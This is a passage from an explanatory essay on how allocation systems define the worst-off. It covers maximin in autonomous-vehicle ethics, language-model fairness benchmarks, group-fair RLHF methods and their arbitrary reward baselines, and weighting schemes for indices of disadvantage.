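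Later designs have mixed maximin with other aims. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues combined priority for the worst-off with reducing total risk, treating people equally, considering who is responsible for the danger, and limiting acceptable risk. They tested the program in 2,000 simulated traffic situations. Adding other aims makes extreme results less likely, but someone then has to decide how much each aim counts.

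These algorithms measure only the harm that a crash might do, not whether a pedestrian is poor or unhappy, or how many years of life they would lose if killed. A German government ethics commission ruled in 2017 that cars must not choose between people by age, sex or physical condition when an accident is unavoidable. At NICE, by contrast, age affects every calculation of severity.

Physical condition can still affect the result by changing a person's chance of survival. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die if a car hits them at the same speed, so maximin on survival chances tends to protect the older person. It also tends to steer a car towards a motorcyclist who wears a helmet and away from one who doesn't, which penalises the rider for being careful.

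### Before and after chance decides

The worst-off person can be defined as the one who faces the greatest risk or the one who actually suffers the greatest harm. The two definitions can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a car has two options. Option A is certain to kill either Ana or Dev, with an equal chance of each. Option B has a 60 percent chance of killing Ana and puts Dev in no danger.

| | Ana's risk | Dev's risk | Highest individual risk | Chance that someone dies |
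|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Option B | 60% | 0% | 60% | 60% |

Maximin favors A when applied to individual risks, because nobody then faces more than a 50 percent risk of death. When applied to final outcomes, it favors B, because someone always dies under A, while under B there is a 40 percent chance that both people live.

Who is worst off also changes. Before the crash, Ana and Dev are equally badly off under A, and Ana is worse off than Dev under B. After the crash, one of them is dead and the other unharmed under A, while both may be fine under B.

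A defender of A can say that Ana has a stronger complaint about B than either of them has about A, since B exposes her to the greatest individual risk. This argument appeals to people who think a choice must be justifiable to each person separately, because Ana faces only her own risk and does not experience the total number of deaths.

But the case for A depends on not knowing who would die under it. Suppose the car's sensors improved enough to show this. Whether it was Ana or Dev, the highest individual risk would be 100 percent under A and 60 percent under B, so maximin would pick B. We can therefore tell in advance that this information would lead the car to choose B. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve use this kind of reasoning in *Decide As You Would With Full Information!* (2013) to argue against relying on people's prospects alone.

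Judging options by their final outcomes also has a problem, which the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. A third option, C, is certain to kill Dev and leave Ana unharmed. A and C both end with one person dead and one alive, so a rule based only on the pattern of final outcomes ranks them equally. Yet A seems fairer, because it gives Dev a chance of surviving. Using fairness to break ties would favour A over C without favouring A over B.

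A prioritarian formula can also be applied at either stage. When applied to the chances of survival, the sum of square roots is 1.41 for A and 1.63 for B, so it picks B, as does looking at final outcomes. Only a much steeper formula, such as the sum of −1/x³, picks A. The disagreement in this example therefore comes from both giving extreme priority to the person at greatest risk and looking at risks instead of outcomes.

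For a carmaker, the choice also depends on when it measures the risk. Its software may face this kind of choice many times, and over 100 such cases A would kill 100 people and B about 60. Before anyone sets out, people may not know whether they will be in Ana's position or Dev's. If both positions are equally likely, each person's risk is 50 percent under A and 30 percent under B, so even a carmaker that applies maximin to individual risks would choose B.

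That argument is weaker if the same people always face the greater risk. If Ana cycles everywhere and Dev always travels by car, a policy of choosing B leaves her with a 60 percent risk and him with none each time the choice arises, even if it saves more lives overall.

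## Language models as judges of need

In four recent tests, language models either shared things out or judged how someone else had shared them. In most of these tests, the researchers had already decided what counts as being well off.

| What is shared | What the researchers fixed in advance | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks among 12 simulated workers | Wellbeing is the number of tasks received | How far to trade equality for output |
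| Treasure among four pirates | What each item is worth to each pirate | Whether its own share is acceptable |
| Beds, drugs and staff time among eight patients | The score is the share of clinical needs met | Who gets what |
| Aid money among people asking for help | Everyone in a group has the same type of need | Whose claim is strongest, by any measure |

The first three tests can show which priority rule a model follows. Only the last test requires the model to read about a person's life and supply its own measure of wellbeing.

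### Tests that supply the measure

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example in which two people value three goods at 45, 20 and 35 and at 35, 40 and 25. One division of the goods gives the two people totals of 45 and 65, another gives 80 and 40, and a third gives 35 each. The first is best under maximin, the second under a rule that maximises the total, and the third under a rule that considers only equality. A model's choice in such a test reveals its rule but not its measure of wellbeing, because the prompt already puts a number on each person's gain.

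Hosseini and Khanna gave problems of this kind to four models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models mostly looked for divisions in which nobody would prefer someone else's share, and used maximin only to choose among those. People more often chose the most equal division. But when given a menu of divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose equality too, so even the rule they followed depended on how the question was asked.

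In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, the model under test assigns 50 reading or maths problems to workers, which are smaller language models, in each of 63 cases. Its score is its return on investment multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. The best of the 20 models scored 30.13 and the worst, GPT-5-High, scored 17.97. Choosing workers at random scored 27.63, higher than 15 of the models. Giving each task to the worker that had received the fewest, which is maximin applied to tasks, scored 36.46, higher than all 20 models.

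These results depend on treating every task as a benefit. An extra shift might help Ana, who needs the wages, but harm Ben, who is ill. If tasks were burdens, the worker with the most tasks would be the worst off, and the same allocations would have to be scored differently. The models' behaviour was also easy to change. Threats and temptations in the prompt made them share more equally, while limits on answer length made them favour output even more.

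*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models and people judge divisions of treasure among pirates. In one prompt, the whole treasure is worth 236 dollars to the model's pirate, who receives a trophy and a jacket together worth 73 dollars, which is more than a quarter of the total (59 dollars). The model must say whether this is acceptable. Each model answered the same questions as 150 people. The models in the main comparison matched between 55 and 67 percent of the individual answers, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models were more inclined than people to accept a division that left nobody envious, and they almost never accepted a swap that helped someone else but left them worse off.

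The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced the pirates with refugees. But the prompt includes only how much each refugee values an item, so a refugee who values a blanket at 40 may be healthy or dying. Under most of the standards in this study, as in Dworkin's envy test, each person values the shares on their own scale, so nobody has to compare one person's wellbeing with another's. Han and colleagues deliberately left out standards based on need.

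The hospital test is harder to interpret. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) describes 600 debates about invented emergency patients, run with the models Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. In each debate, two agents argue for three rounds over how to share three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, drugs, nursing hours and surgery slots. One agent draws on documents about an ethical theory, while the other has either no such guidance or instructions to favour certain social groups over patients with greater clinical need.

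The Rawlsian score is the lowest share of clinical needs met for any patient. If Ben needs a bed, a ventilator and nursing but gets only nursing, his share is one third. Any amount counts as meeting a need, so one hour of nursing counts as much as forty. The prioritarian score uses a second measure of who is worst-off. It gives extra weight to patients of low social status, such as refugees, instead of to patients whose needs are least met.

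When the other agent had no guidance, an agent with documents about Rawls reached an average Rawlsian score of 0.668, and one with documents about prioritarianism reached 0.743. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models lean towards prioritarianism whatever their instructions. But the agents also saw each patient's age, condition, social status and rough chance of survival. An agent trying to help the worst-off patient may have picked the one least likely to survive. It would then score poorly because it used a different measure of who was worst off, even though it followed the right rule.

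### Requests for help in ordinary words

In Lukk's FairFund-Bench, the model is not told how badly off each person is. The 600 requests come from 75 handwritten letters, which combine 15 situations with five accounts of how the trouble began. The prompt's only question is about "funding priority".

On average, the 14 models gave 469 dollars more to people whose trouble had an outside cause than to people who had caused it through an ordinary misjudgement. They gave 691 dollars more to people who had made an ordinary misjudgement than to people whose trouble had a stigmatised cause, such as a drink-driving crash. Adding that the person had taken a corrective step, such as starting counselling, raised the average amount by 795 dollars.

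The models can treat claims as equal. In obvious comparisons where only the race or gender suggested by the claimants' names differed, the typical model split the money equally every time. It did so about 3 percent of the time when the letters differed only in the cause of the claimants' trouble.

Lukk compares this pattern with how people judge who deserves help. Some of the pattern could also arise if the models were measuring expected gain. A tenant who is still drinking may lose the next job as well, so a model might expect a grant to do that tenant less good. Lukk tried two other wordings on some of the requests. The table gives the gap in dollars for the typical model.

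| Wording of the prompt | Outside cause over self-caused | Corrective step over none |
|---|---|---|
| Funding priority | 165 | 100 |
| Who would benefit most | 280 | 433 |
| Who is most deserving | 381 | 467 |

Asking about benefit widened both gaps, which suggests that the models connect the cause of someone's trouble with how much a grant would help. Asking about what people deserve widened them further, though only slightly for people who had taken a corrective step. Lukk labels the second wording "need", but it is about the size of a gain, and none of the wordings is about who is worst off now.

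The design also prevents any comparison between different kinds of need, because each group contains only medical, only rent or only education requests. Within a group, the situations affect the amounts a good deal, but they differ in too many ways at once to show whether a model is responding to income, health or distress.

### Varying one fact at a time

None of these tests varies income, health and reported satisfaction separately, and possibly no published test of a language model does. Such a test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could write a letter from Dev that gives his income, health, life satisfaction and what he would pay for perfect health, then change one fact at a time and see whether he moves up or down the model's list. The table shows how each change would affect him under four measures.

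| Change to Dev's letter | Income | Health | Life satisfaction | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He earns 2,000 less | worse off | same | same | worse off |
| His health falls from 60 to 50 | same | worse off | same | worse off |
| He rates his life at 3, not 5 | same | same | worse off | same |
| He would pay 4,000 for perfect health, not 10,000 | same | same | same | better off |

A model that responded to the first two changes but not to the others would be using something like a composite index with the same weights for everyone. Researchers could then estimate the weights. If the model ranked someone with an income of 24,000 and a health score of 35 equal to someone with an income of 14,000 and a health score of 75, it would be treating 40 points of health as worth 10,000 of income, or 250 per point.

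Every letter would have to state all the facts, because a model given only a person's illness may infer that the person is also poor and unhappy. The researchers would have to ask the model who is worst off now, so that its answers didn't reflect expected gains. They would first need to check for circular rankings, as Pokharel and colleagues did, because no single score can produce them.

Asking the model which measure it used would be easier but less reliable. Han and colleagues read the written reasoning of three models and found that the standard the models cited depended more on the wording of the question than on the division they were judging.

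### A learned reward as the measure

Developers can also build a measure of wellbeing into a language model when they train it on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that the chosen answers tend to score higher. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

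A single reward model for everyone tends to fit the majority's preferences. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) simulated two groups of users with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model correctly predicted about 72 percent of the larger group's choices and 42 percent of the smaller group's, which is worse than chance. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) finds, in a controlled setting, that averaging people's preferences systematically underserves minorities.

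Chakraborty and colleagues' alternative sorts users into groups by the choices they make and fits a reward model to each group. Each training step finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise it. This is maximin with learned reward as the measure. In one experiment, the resulting model's answers beat the original model's in 57.5 percent of comparisons for one group and 60 percent for the other. With a single reward model trained on the ten-to-one data, the figures were 55 and 45 percent.

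The "worst-off" group here is the one that likes the answers least. Its members could be rich, healthy and otherwise content. If Chloe wants short answers and gets long ones, she may belong to the group with the lowest reward, while Ana, who has the lowest income, belongs to a group that by this measure needs no further help. This may be a reasonable measure for a company improving a chatbot, but not for a fund deciding who should get a grant.

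### Why the lowest reward is arbitrary

Comparing groups by reward has a mathematical problem too. The usual model of choice, named after Bradley and Terry, says that the chance of someone choosing answer A over answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between two rewards. This is harmless if there is only one group, because the constant doesn't affect which answer scores highest. With several groups, adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group counts as worst off.

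Suppose a developer can train a chatbot in style X or style Y and has fitted a reward model to each of two groups. The last two rows add 0.5 to all of the first group's rewards.

| | First group | Second group | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style X | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Style Y | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Style X, after adding 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Style Y, after adding 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

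With the original numbers, the first group is worst off under style X, and maximin picks style Y. After the addition, the second group is worst off under both styles, and maximin picks style X. Both sets of numbers fit the data equally well, because both imply that the first group chooses Y over X about 55 percent of the time and that the second group chooses X over Y equally often. Each group's zero is arbitrary, which rules out maximin (see the earlier table of comparability conditions).

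We also can't assume that a unit of reward is the same size for every group. If Ana's group chooses its preferred answer 90 percent of the time and Dev's group does so 60 percent of the time, the inferred reward gaps are 2.2 and 0.4. The difference could arise because Ana's group cares more about which answer it gets, or because Dev's group read the answers less carefully. This problem is likely to be widespread, because most of the methods that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys use only choices between pairs of answers.

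### How the methods set the constant

MaxMin-RLHF, as Chakraborty and colleagues describe it, trains a reward model on each group's choices and then compares the groups' average rewards. Adding a constant to all of a model's rewards doesn't change the choices it predicts, and the algorithm has no step that fixes this constant. Which group counts as worst off can therefore depend on accidents of training, such as a reward model's starting weights. The paper's experiments can still show that both groups prefer the new answers, because the researchers tested this with separate comparisons.

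Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) write in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF has become the standard approach to fairness between groups with different preferences. They address another weakness, that a small group supplies too little data to fit its own reward model well. Their method uses everybody's choices to learn features the groups share, then learns how much weight each group gives to each feature. In a test with simulated users and school maths problems, the smaller group wanted long explanations. When it made up 5 percent of users, its average score was 0.288 with the new method and 0.137 with MaxMin-RLHF. When it made up 15 or 20 percent, MaxMin-RLHF did slightly better.

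In Mukherjee and colleagues' mathematical model, a reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with no constant added, so an answer whose features were all zero would be worth zero to every group. This zero point is a convention, and nothing in the data shows that such an answer would leave the groups equally satisfied. Mukherjee and colleagues mention that earlier work shifts rewards by a fixed reference point, but they omit this shift for clarity. With several groups, the shift could matter because it can lower one group's rewards more than another's.

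They also state that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal chatbot would give the most varied answers. This can't be true for every choice of constant, because adding 0.5 to a group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward without changing any group's ideal chatbot. A developer who ranked groups by variety instead would avoid this problem, but might give priority to people who hardly mind which answer they get.

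Other methods minimise the largest training error of any group. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change this error, because it depends only on differences in reward. But the worst-off group is then the one whose choices the model predicts least accurately, and a group that chooses almost at random will always be hard to predict, however content its members are.

The most recent of these methods does not compare the groups' rewards. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let a chatbot give different answers to different groups of people, and the groups may overlap. They train it so that, within each group, no fixed mix of answers would win many more comparisons against the chatbot's answers than it would lose. The method uses only people's choices, so it needs no constant.

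To draw any conclusions about welfare, Brodkey and colleagues must also assume that everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices follow their utilities with the same amount of random error. They then divide the utility a group could get from its best fixed mix by the utility it actually gets. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, this ratio averaged 1.08 for the worst-served group, compared with 1.28 under a method that served everyone the same mix.

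A high ratio identifies a group that could do much better, which may not be the worst-off group. A group that gets 0.6 and could get 0.8 has a ratio of 1.33, while a group that gets 0.3 and could get no more has a ratio of 1, although it has half as much utility. The ratio still depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 0.2 to both of the first group's figures lowers its ratio to 1.25 without changing any choice its members would make.

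*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between these methods and social choice theory as not yet settled practice. Choices between answers don't give developers enough information to compare groups by their level of reward. Developers could ask people to compare each answer with getting no answer, and set the value of no answer at zero for everyone. But if Dev is asking about a symptom and can't afford a doctor, getting no answer may be much worse for him than for Chloe, who can pay to see one tomorrow.

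## Choosing a measure for a particular system

Someone who builds a system to help the worst-off has to pick a measure even though philosophers disagree about which is right. Some writers think each institution should use a measure suited to what it hands out. Others think somebody must judge people's lives as a whole, or that the measure must be one the people affected could accept.

### A separate measure for each institution

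Elster's *Local Justice* examines how draft boards, universities, transplant services and similar bodies choose between people. Elster (2012) observes in *Local justice and interpersonal comparisons* that these bodies sometimes compare people's welfare but more often compare proxies for it. A hospital can compare illness and a school can compare learning, so neither has to decide whether Ben's illness is worse than Chloe's unhappiness.

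*Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2021) applies this idea to AI. An institution may rank people by need, by gain or by how well off they would end up, as in the liver example. In each case it supplies its own proxy for welfare, such as QALYs in medicine or the VI-SPDAT score in homeless services.

But knowing what an institution hands out may not settle what it should measure. Pies and Viebranz (2007), in *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit*, quote Elster's example of a transplant service that wants to use its kidneys efficiently. It could choose the patient least likely to reject the kidney, the patient who would spend the most years off dialysis (usually someone young), or the patient whose treatment would cost least overall (usually someone who can go back to paid work). Elster's work also mainly describes what institutions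 do, which doesn't show that they are right to do it.

Separate decisions can also have bad combined effects. Das warns that a series of locally just decisions may cause wider problems for a particular group. Suppose a housing office can either raise Ana's wellbeing by 2 points and Dev's by 6, or raise both by 3. A health service can either raise Ana's by 6 and Dev's by 2, or raise both by 3. If each follows maximin and considers only the gains it provides, both choose the equal option, and Ana and Dev gain 6 points each instead of the 8 they would have gained from the two unequal options.

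### Judging lives as a whole

In *Disadvantage*, Wolff and de Shalit accept that a nurse deciding whom to see next should look at illness, but they point out that problems spread from one part of life to another. An activist told them about single mothers on a workfare scheme who couldn't afford proper childcare and left their infants with illegal carers, some of whom looked after as many as ten children. Those children may later do badly at school, struggle to find work and become ill. A health service that looks only at illness would treat them when they became ill but do nothing about the poor childcare that led to it.

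Closer cooperation between agencies might solve that, but it would not settle how a government should divide its budget between them. Wolff and de Shalit consider a government that tries to bring everyone up to a minimum in every area of life. When money is short, it would raise as many people as possible to the minimum, even if the same money could do far more for people well below it. If it also counts progress below the minimum, it has to weigh progress in health against progress in housing, a comparison the minimums were supposed to avoid. They conclude that a government needs some overall index of disadvantage, at least when it sets budgets.

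Their index uses many sets of weights. Suppose a government has divided society into 50 groups, and public consultation has produced 20 sets of weights. The government ranks the groups once with each set. If the same ten groups are almost always in the bottom quarter, the government can help them first without deciding which weights are right. This works if people broadly agree on the weights or if disadvantages cluster, meaning that the same people do badly in many areas.

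The evidence is mixed on whether different disadvantages cluster in the same people. *Clustering of health, crime and social-welfare inequality in 4 million citizens* (Richmond-Rakerd, D’Souza and colleagues, 2020) studied people in New Zealand and Denmark. In the New Zealand data, the group with the highest needs also reported low life satisfaction in midlife. But *Overlaps in Dimensions of Poverty* (Bradshaw and Finch, 2003) found little overlap in Britain between people with low incomes, people who felt poor and people who lacked things the public considers necessities.

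Both findings can be true. In the German survey, the poorest and the least satisfied groups overlapped more than they would by chance, but most people in each group were not in the other. That much overlap might justify extra money for poor districts, but the fund couldn't use it to determine whether Ana or Chloe is worse off.

Wolff and de Shalit suggest that if the ranking changes with every set of weights, society may be reasonably equal, because nobody is clearly worst off. People would be fairly evenly matched overall, like decathletes whose order depends on the scoring. That equality would be little comfort to the four applicants, whose disadvantages don't cluster, because Ben still can't get around town and Chloe is still miserable.

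### A measure that people can accept

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) starts from Rawls's argument that the principles behind a society's main institutions must be public. AI systems now help decide who gets welfare, credit and parole, so Gabriel thinks the same requirement applies to them. People must be able to find out what principles such a system follows, and to accept them despite their different ideas of a good life. An organisation therefore can't justify the system by its private goals alone. It must test the system before using it and explain in nontechnical language how well it performs.

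This requirement rules out some measures. The German composite index gave employment more weight than health because of a statistical procedure, and a sick claimant couldn't be expected to accept that as a reason. But several measures could meet the requirement. Ana could offer good public reasons for measuring income, and Ben could offer equally good ones for measuring health.

Gabriel also thinks these systems should make the worst-off at least as well off as any alternative design would. Which system does this again depends on the measure. Gabriel follows Rawls in using primary goods, but someone who thinks Chloe is worst off could accept the same principle and want a different system.

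### A hospital, a cash programme and an assistant

The local approach suits a hospital well. Doctors can treat Ben's illness but can't do much about Ana's income, and most patients would accept illness as a reason for treating someone first. Judging patients' whole lives has a bad history. Das recalls a Seattle committee that relied heavily on "social worth" to decide who got dialysis in the 1960s, and based it largely on economic status. Wolff and de Shalit's index is meant for the officials who set the hospital's budget, not for its doctors. Gabriel's requirement is most useful for checking the proxy. Predicted cost may help a hospital control its spending, but a very sick patient with low predicted costs could reasonably reject it as a measure of need.

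Cash is harder to match with a measure, because people can spend it on anything. Ben would spend the grant on taxis and Dev might spend it on treatment, so income is not an obvious measure even for a programme that hands out money. An overall measure suits cash better than it suits surgery, if the programme can collect the data. Gabriel's requirement, however, favours a simpler measure that people can check for themselves. A rejected family can dispute a rule about motorbikes more easily than a score based on months of phone records.

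A general-purpose assistant, such as a chatbot, has no particular good to distribute. When a hospital uses it, it can adopt the hospital's measure, but a user may paste in letters from four people and ask who needs help most. Judging each person's overall wellbeing seems natural here, though the letters may leave out income or health. Gabriel is unsure how far principles of justice extend beyond a society's main institutions, and someone deciding which cousin to help can presumably use any measure they like. But if thousands of charities consult the same assistant, one unstated measure could put the same kinds of people last everywhere. Gabriel thinks the demand for public justification may well apply to technologies with effects that large. The assistant could ask what the user wants to measure, or name the measure it used and say who would come first under another.

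### Dominance and adding ranks

If the fund can't agree on one measure, it could look for an applicant who does worse than another on every measure. But this dominance test ranks none of the six pairs of applicants once life satisfaction is included, and adding more measures makes it less useful. If the measures were unrelated, one person would be ahead on all of them in a quarter of pairs with three measures, and in about 1 pair in 500 with ten. These figures would be higher if people who do badly on one measure also tend to do badly on the others.

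Another method is to add up each person's ranks. In the table, 1 means worst off, and the person with the lowest total gets the grant. Ana and Ben tie on life satisfaction, so they share third and fourth place.

| | Income | Health | Life satisfaction | Equivalent income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 10.5 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 10.5 |
| Chloe | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
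| Dev | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Dev comes first because he is worst off on one measure and second worst on the other three. This seems a sensible compromise, although ranks don't show the size of the gaps between people. If Ana's income fell to 1,000, her equivalent income would fall below Dev's, and he would no longer be worst off on any measure. He would still get the grant, with a rank total of 8 against the next-lowest total of 9.5.

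Ranks also make it hard to see when measures overlap. Equivalent income is calculated from income and health, so the table partly counts both twice. This doesn't change who wins here, but in other cases it could. Suppose the fund replaced equivalent income with two more signs of illness, mobility and days in pain, and both ranked the applicants in the same order as health. Ben's total would be 9.5 and Dev's 10, so Ben would win because the fund had counted his illness three times.

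Even adding an applicant can change how the others are ranked. If Eve applies, with an income of 15,000, a health score of 55 and an equivalent income of 12,000, Ana moves ahead of Ben, although neither of their situations has changed.

### Who sets the weights

A weighted index takes the size of gaps into account. Suppose the fund adds life satisfaction, divided by 10, to its earlier index of income and health. With equal weights on all three, Dev has the lowest score at 0.50, followed by Ben at 0.55, Ana at 0.61 and Chloe at 0.68.

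The fund could let the people affected choose the weights. Das describes one system in which stakeholders build computer models of their own views and the models vote, and another that estimates weights from people's views on who should get a kidney first. The outcome can depend on how the views are combined. Suppose a panel has three members. One puts a weight of 0.8 on income, one on health and one on life satisfaction, and each puts 0.1 on each of the other two measures. One would choose Ana, one Ben and one Chloe, and all three would put Dev second. Dev gets no votes if each member votes for one applicant, but he wins if the fund averages their weights.

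Das also worries that a system that learns from people's preferences may copy their prejudices. Wolff and de Shalit would combine public consultation with philosophical argument, partly because people may know little about lives unlike their own. Their interviews suggest that people who deliberate can identify priorities more easily than exact numbers. When asked which areas of life mattered most, people gave long lists, and they made hard choices only when limited to three.

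The fund may not need exact numbers. It could try every combination of weights and report how often each person comes last.

| | Any weights | At least 0.2 on each measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 17% | under 1% |
| Ben | 31% | 15% |
| Chloe | 18% | under 1% |
| Dev | 34% | 85% |

If any weights are allowed, it remains unsettled who is worst off. If the panel agrees only that each measure deserves at least a fifth of the weight, either Dev or Ben comes out worst off in nearly every case. The percentages don't measure the probability that Dev is worst off, because some weights may be much easier to defend than others. Anyone who gives health more than about 0.44 of the weight will still choose Ben over Dev.

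The ranking depends on the formula as well as the weights. Elster notes that points systems usually add scores, which fixes the rate at which one good makes up for another. Multiplying the scores makes a very low one harder to offset. With equal weights, Dev is lowest either way, but the next lowest is Ben if the fund adds the scores and Ana if it multiplies them.

### Reserving help for each measure

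A fund with several grants could reserve some for each measure. If it has three and reserves one each for the lowest income, the worst health and the lowest life satisfaction, they go to Ana, Ben and Chloe. Dev, who came first both when ranks were added and when the measures had equal weights, is the only one who gets nothing. Reserving grants protects people who do very badly on one measure, while an index tends to favour people who do fairly badly on several.

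Group size also matters, because in the weighted system that Moon and Guha analyse, a person's chance is the number of places reserved for their category divided by the number of people in it. If 50 grants are reserved for 500 poor applicants and another 50 for 100 ill applicants, a poor applicant has a 10 percent chance and an ill applicant has a 50 percent chance. If only 40 ill people apply, the simple version of the system leaves 10 grants unspent, though many real programmes would give them to other applicants. Moon and Guha also assume that each person belongs to only one category. A fund would need a rule for someone who is both poor and ill, since giving that person a health place leaves an income place for somebody else.

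### What a designer would have to disclose

Applicants can contest the choice of measure only if they know what it was and how it affected them. A fund that used the index with equal weights might publish something like this.

| | What the fund publishes |
|---|---|
| Measure | An average of income, health and life satisfaction |
| Proxies | Last year's tax return, a health questionnaire and one survey question |
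| Weights | One third each, after dividing income by 40,000, health by 100 and life satisfaction by 10 |
| Who moves | Dev gets the grant. Ben would get it if health had a weight above 0.44, Ana if income had a weight above 0.59, and Chloe if life satisfaction had a weight above 0.59 (with the rest split equally) |

Each row is open to a different objection. Dev might accept the measure but object that last year's tax return doesn't show he has since lost his job. Ben might accept the proxies but argue that health should count for half.

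The last row matters because a rule can look neutral when it isn't. In another of Elster's examples, quoted by Pies and Viebranz, Yale began seeking students from a wider range of places in the 1920s to reduce the number of Jewish students from New York. Nobody could have learned that from the policy's wording, but comparing who got in with who would have got in under another rule might have revealed it. A large programme could publish such comparisons for groups instead of named people, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared predicted cost with illness.

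Disclosure also makes a system easier to game. Roth's *Local Justice* (1993), a review of Elster's book, describes American doctors who put unborn babies on a transplant waiting list so the babies would build up waiting time and gain priority, which meant the rules had to change. Das cites research on checking people's answers afterwards, which can give them a reason to be truthful.
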